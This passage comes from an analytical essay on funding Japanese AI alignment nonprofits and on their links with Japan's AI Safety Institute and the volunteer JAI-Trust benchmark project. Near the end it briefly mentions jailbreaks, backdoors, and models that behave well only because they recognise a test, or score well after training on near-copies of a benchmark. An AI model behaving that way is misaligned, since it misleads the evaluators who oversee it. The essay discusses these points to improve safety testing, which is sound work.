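Koskinen estimates that an entry-level researcher in the United States costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as a mid-career researcher in Japan. The researcher in Japan earns about ¥6.5 million, or $40,000, and taxes, insurance and other costs add 50%, for a total of $60,000. Entry-level research jobs in the United States pay about $80,000 to $110,000, and adding 30% brings the total to roughly $105,000 to $140,000.

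Koskinen compares the pay of beginners in America with that of experienced people in Japan, and he points out that he used the lower end of American pay. His estimate is cautious in this respect, because experienced Americans presumably earn more and a comparison at the same level would make Japan look even cheaper.

Another mismatch, by contrast, may overstate the difference in cost. The American salaries come from job advertisements, including those on 80,000 Hours, a careers site that lists many AI safety jobs, while the Japanese salary is an average for researchers in general. People who can do technical AI research could often earn more than that at a company in Tokyo. If hiring one took a salary of ¥10 million, the total cost would be about $92,000, and the American posts would cost only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much.

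The ratio also depends on a weak yen. At 130 yen to the dollar instead of about 160, the same Japanese researcher would cost $75,000, and the ratio would fall to between 1.4 and 1.9. A fund that raised dollars and promised salaries in yen would need to allow for changes in the exchange rate.

Alignment research is probably cheaper to fund in Japan than in Berkeley or London, though it is unclear by how much, and lower salaries are good value for money only if the research is good. Some of the savings might have to go on mentors and travel, because new researchers in Tokyo have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

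### Time, money and the next donors

Rogers put volunteers' time ahead of money in 2025, and Koskinen put money first a year later, but their circumstances differed, since Noeon was still helping to put on a conference in Tokyo when Rogers wrote. Koskinen says many volunteers would love to work on AI safety full-time, but good people may not leave secure jobs to do it, particularly for a 12-month grant. Funding two or three posts for several years would test this at a fraction of the cost of the full plan.

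Koskinen has little hope of funding from J-AISI, which runs no grant programme. He wants foreign donors to know about Japan before Anthropic sells shares to the public, which could make many of its employees rich enough to become donors. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Coefficient Giving was already on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and it had given $36 million to a single American safety organisation, Redwood Research, the previous November.

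$2.1 million is very little next to these sums. But a large funder's staff have limited time, and assessing a small group in an unfamiliar country can take as long as assessing a large one at home. Richer donors would make this problem worse unless they hired more people to read applications, so a trusted intermediary in Tokyo may become more useful as funding increases. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would give through it.

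## Links with Japan's AI Safety Institute

J-AISI has far more money than Japan's nonprofit alignment groups, and Koskinen writes that attempts to get them some of that money have failed. The two sides have met at public events, but there is no sign of a formal agreement, contract or grant between them.

### Mandate, staff and budget

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered J-AISI's creation in December 2023, a month after Britain founded its own institute. The Information-technology Promotion Agency houses the secretariat, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. As of July 2026, J-AISI lists 12 ministries and agencies and five public bodies as participants. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews policy, and J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee for the institute's projects.

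J-AISI studies evaluation methods and standards for the government, gathers knowledge from industry and universities, and works with similar institutes abroad. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security, transparency and reducing physical, psychological and economic risks. The definition does not mention losing control of a superintelligence, the nonprofits' main worry, although that would be a physical risk.

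Koskinen reports that J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026 and that its supplementary budget rose from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in fiscal 2025. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, confirms all three figures. The 31 include people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is probably lower. The plan would increase the staff to 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and the prime minister has asked for about 200, as in Britain.

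Koskinen calls this budget "overabundant", which is only partly fair. The money is supplementary, and in April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still considering how to give J-AISI stable funding. The government has also assigned the money to particular tasks, including tests of Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents, preparations for testing frontier models, and research by another public institute on robots that work alongside people. Still, J-AISI has about 30 people to spend 23 times its previous budget, so Koskinen is probably right that it will struggle to use the money well.

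### Contacts so far

The best-documented contact is the governance forum in Yokohama on 30 June 2024, where both Takahashi and Murakami spoke. ALIGN was one of the forum's nine hosts, and Takahashi and Kanai were two of its eight organisers. According to OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), Takahashi spoke in the morning session, on the potential and dangers of AI, and Murakami in the afternoon session, on aligning research with social values. Murakami argued in her abstract that AI was changing too fast for binding regulation, so guidelines and information were more important.

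Kadoi reports that at ALIGN's launch symposium, probably in September 2024, representatives of J-AISI, ALIGN and an industry body called the AI Governance Association all said they wanted to collaborate. Takahashi's abstract for the Yokohama forum dates ALIGN's founding to 2023, well before the symposium.

The link at the symposium consisted of attendance and a statement of goodwill. Collaboration with the AI Governance Association, the industry body, is easier to trace because J-AISI's annual report mentions talks and panels at events including the association's. The report mentions neither ALIGN nor AI Safety Tokyo.

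Koskinen describes AI Safety Tokyo's collaboration with J-AISI as "mostly limited to running events together". That would be a stronger link than the attendance the group itself has described, but he does not name any joint events. They may have been too small to appear in J-AISI's annual report, or J-AISI may have played only a minor part in them. AI Safety Tokyo names ALIGN and Effective Altruism Japan as groups it works alongside, but not J-AISI.

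There is no evidence that J-AISI took part in TAIS. None of the nine speakers named in the organisers' 2024 report came from J-AISI, and neither did the two workshop leaders in 2025. Its staff may have been in the audience.

The two sides also go to some of the same conferences. At JSAI's annual conference on 29 May 2025, Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues (2025) described J-AISI's international testing work in *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について*. Hayashi's talk there on the dilemma of AGI development has the same date in its title. This is a weak link, since anyone in Japanese AI research might speak at JSAI.

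In January 2026, J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held their own forum in Hiroshima. J-AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* (2025) lists sessions on Japanese policy, companies, foreign safety institutes, research institutions and international organisations. It lists no session for nonprofits, although someone from ALIGN could have spoken as a researcher.

Formal ties are harder to find. J-AISI has partnership agreements with five public organisations: RIKEN, IPA, and the national institutes for informatics, communications technology, and industrial science. Takahashi's post at RIKEN gives ALIGN an indirect connection at most. He also sits on the AI governance panel of the communications ministry, one of the 12 ministries and agencies behind J-AISI. He can probably reach officials who deal with J-AISI, but the panel is not a J-AISI committee. None of the five executives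 listed in J-AISI's July 2026 overview is a known officer of ALIGN or AI Safety Tokyo.

### Why no money has passed

The simplest reason is that J-AISI runs no grant programme. Koskinen adds that its reporting duties make every payment or partnership a lot of work, so it tends to avoid small ones. J-AISI's annual report supports his account of the bureaucracy, describing a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies and whose many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

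Koskinen also blames the staffing. J-AISI confirms that its secretariat includes many people on loan from government and private companies. He thinks many of those hired through government channels know little about AI safety and are not interested in it. He is an outsider, though he has talked to people at J-AISI. He says that talented people have joined too, but that bureaucracy has made it hard for them to do useful work.

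His claim that many of J-AISI's leaders are also executives at large technology companies seems exaggerated. In June 2025 its two deputy directors were the head of an IPA centre and a former ministry official. Murakami is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, but Sompo is an insurer. Her second job does illustrate his more modest point that leaders with two jobs have limited time for J-AISI.

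A deeper obstacle is J-AISI's purpose. According to Koskinen, METI and IPA mainly want to create good conditions for investment in AI capabilities. The Cabinet Office's plan openly states that J-AISI's purpose is to have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ryan Kidd suggested almost the opposite, that J-AISI help to slow progress towards AGI. Groups concerned with existential risk may therefore seem awkward partners, even when they only want to do technical research.

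Other government money is no easier to get. Koskinen writes that it comes through projects commissioned by NEDO, a state agency for industrial research, and through GENIAC, METI's computing subsidy programme, both designed for companies and consortia. Slides published by AIST (2025), the national institute for industrial science, are consistent with his description of GENIAC. They show that its first round paid half of large companies' cloud-computing costs and gave smaller companies and start-ups a fixed subsidy. The money was for developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend, so a nonprofit that studies existing models would have little use for it.

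A contract between J-AISI and ALIGN is more plausible than a grant. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) describes a project in which J-AISI will pay outside organisations to produce safety datasets and software. The targets include three published datasets and a program for evaluating AI systems. One diagram lists the recipients as private companies, but another lists "private companies and others", which might include a nonprofit. ALIGN is a registered association, so it could presumably sign a contract, but it would then have to deliver a specified product on time, which is difficult for volunteers with full-time jobs.

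The British and Canadian institutes fund alignment research through the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion that they announced in July 2025 and that the Cabinet Office's plan mentions. J-AISI's new budget is almost three times as large, and the nonprofits' funding gap is less than 4% of that budget. The obstacle is therefore J-AISI's mandate and procedures more than a shortage of money. Koskinen thinks changing this would take a lot of one-to-one networking with officials, which nobody he knows wants to do unpaid.

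### Does J-AISI evaluate frontier models?

Koskinen says that J-AISI has published no evaluations of frontier models and that its main activities hardly change how he expects AI to turn out. But in the same post he credits it with "limited amounts of research and model evaluations", so the first criticism needs some qualification.

Most of J-AISI's publications are guides for organisations that develop or use AI. One sets out ten perspectives for judging whether a system is safe. Another explains how to plan and carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others cover data quality, responses to AI incidents, and the job of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool that companies can use to run safety tests based on the first two guides. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

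J-AISI has come closest to evaluating models in joint tests with other countries' institutes. The international network for this work has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, and J-AISI leads a track on joint testing. Tsukiji and colleagues describe tests of cybersecurity and of models in several languages. Testing in several languages is useful because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese.

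The network published reports on its second and third exercises in July 2025. The second report's title refers to improving methods for evaluating language models, so that exercise was at least partly about how to test. J-AISI has not published its own assessment of how dangerous a leading model is, and Koskinen is right if that is what he means. His claim goes too far if it also rules out the joint tests, though these are a modest exception.

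The Cabinet Office is as critical of J-AISI as he is. Its plan says that J-AISI lacks the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. J-AISI relies on the work of national research institutes, and contractors such as NEC developed a tool that it released under its own name. It also does not check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. As a result, the plan says, J-AISI has produced only guides for companies. The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But it also oversees J-AISI as head of its council, so it is unlikely to have made up such an embarrassing assessment.

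In *AISIの活動紹介*, Murakami (2026) told a meeting in May that J-AISI was strengthening itself so that it could evaluate AI as the British institute does. She cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and noted that the British institute was already testing a range of models.

On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where AI is heading. J-AISI's *活動(International)* records a second memorandum, with OpenAI, on 29 May 2026. The main terms of the Anthropic memorandum do not include access to models before release. Without that access, J-AISI could only warn people about a model they were already using. But the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to test whether people could misuse new products from companies that have signed such agreements.

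The Cabinet Office's roadmap runs to fiscal 2028 and includes tests of whether AI can help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These tests would be directly relevant to catastrophic risk. The roadmap also includes the arrival of AGI but lists no test of whether people could control such a system, so the nonprofits have a good reason to press J-AISI on this.

Koskinen's second criticism is reasonable for J-AISI's work so far. A guide that helps a Japanese company use a chatbot responsibly may be useful, but it does little to change how the most capable models behave. International work is the main exception, as Koskinen concedes in a footnote. He thinks J-AISI has done well to establish Japan as a neutral party in AI safety governance, and that this might lead to better cooperation between the United States and China. Such cooperation could easily do more good than everything the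 nonprofits have done, but he offers no example, and it would be hard to show how much J-AISI had contributed.

### JAI-Trust

The most practical way for the nonprofits to work with J-AISI is probably through JAI-Trust, a project in which volunteers build benchmarks (fixed sets of tests for comparing systems) for the safety and security of generative AI. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, traces the project to a summer 2025 symposium held by the language-model centre at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), where developers and researchers agreed that they needed a benchmark built by the community. About 60 people came to the first meeting that autumn.

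NII's centre paid most of the project's costs in fiscal 2025, and the project came under J-AISI in fiscal 2026. Satoshi Sekine, who leads the project, works for both organisations. He describes it as a bottom-up effort, while J-AISI says in its annual report that it led the launch. Both descriptions could be partly true, given his two jobs.

Sekine argues that no single organisation should define safety for everyone, and that developers who test only their own models may be unable to do it well or tempted to do it dishonestly. JAI-Trust therefore brings together people from companies, universities and government offices. They work in ten groups:

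- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks in particular fields, starting with agriculture
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- leaks of information
- security and AI agents
- models that handle images or sound as well as text
- robotics
- the software platform for running the tests

Murakami says the results will be the foundation of J-AISI's evaluation system, so a test designed by a volunteer could become official. METI's plan lists much the same categories for the benchmarks it wants J-AISI to develop with contractors.

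JAI-Trust would suit many of the nonprofits' members. Its organizers want more collaborators, and its groups on jailbreaks and on AI agents do work close to alignment research. AI Safety Tokyo has many engineers who could contribute in their spare time, although those who don't speak Japanese might struggle to take part. ALIGN would have less trouble with the language.

Alignment researchers could also help with a weakness in the design. METI's plan calls for two very similar sets of questions and answers, one for training models and one for testing them. A developer who trained a model on the first set would probably get a good score on the second, even if the model still behaved badly in unfamiliar situations. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would also pass. Viktoriya Krakovna's work on honeypots, which she presented at TAIS in 2026, addresses this problem of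 models recognising tests. None of the ten groups is specifically about scheming or loss of control, so someone from ALIGN or AI Safety Tokyo could propose a test for these.

JAI-Trust cannot offer salaries. Its participants are basically volunteers, and its budget goes on computing, data and tools. The computing would help researchers who cannot afford their own, but the nonprofits already have plenty of people working for free. J-AISI's expansion might do more for those who need an income, since it is hiring technical staff, mainly researchers, to reach its target of 60. New hires would have to work on J-AISI's priorities, but could also argue for alignment within the institute.

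No one from ALIGN or AI Safety Tokyo appears among JAI-Trust's leaders. The leaders come mostly from public research institutes and companies such as NTT, Mitsubishi Electric and SBI. The Takahashi who leads the platform group works at Kagoshima University and is not the Takahashi who chairs ALIGN. Sekine counted 122 active members in May 2026 but named only the leaders, so some of the other members may well belong to the nonprofits.
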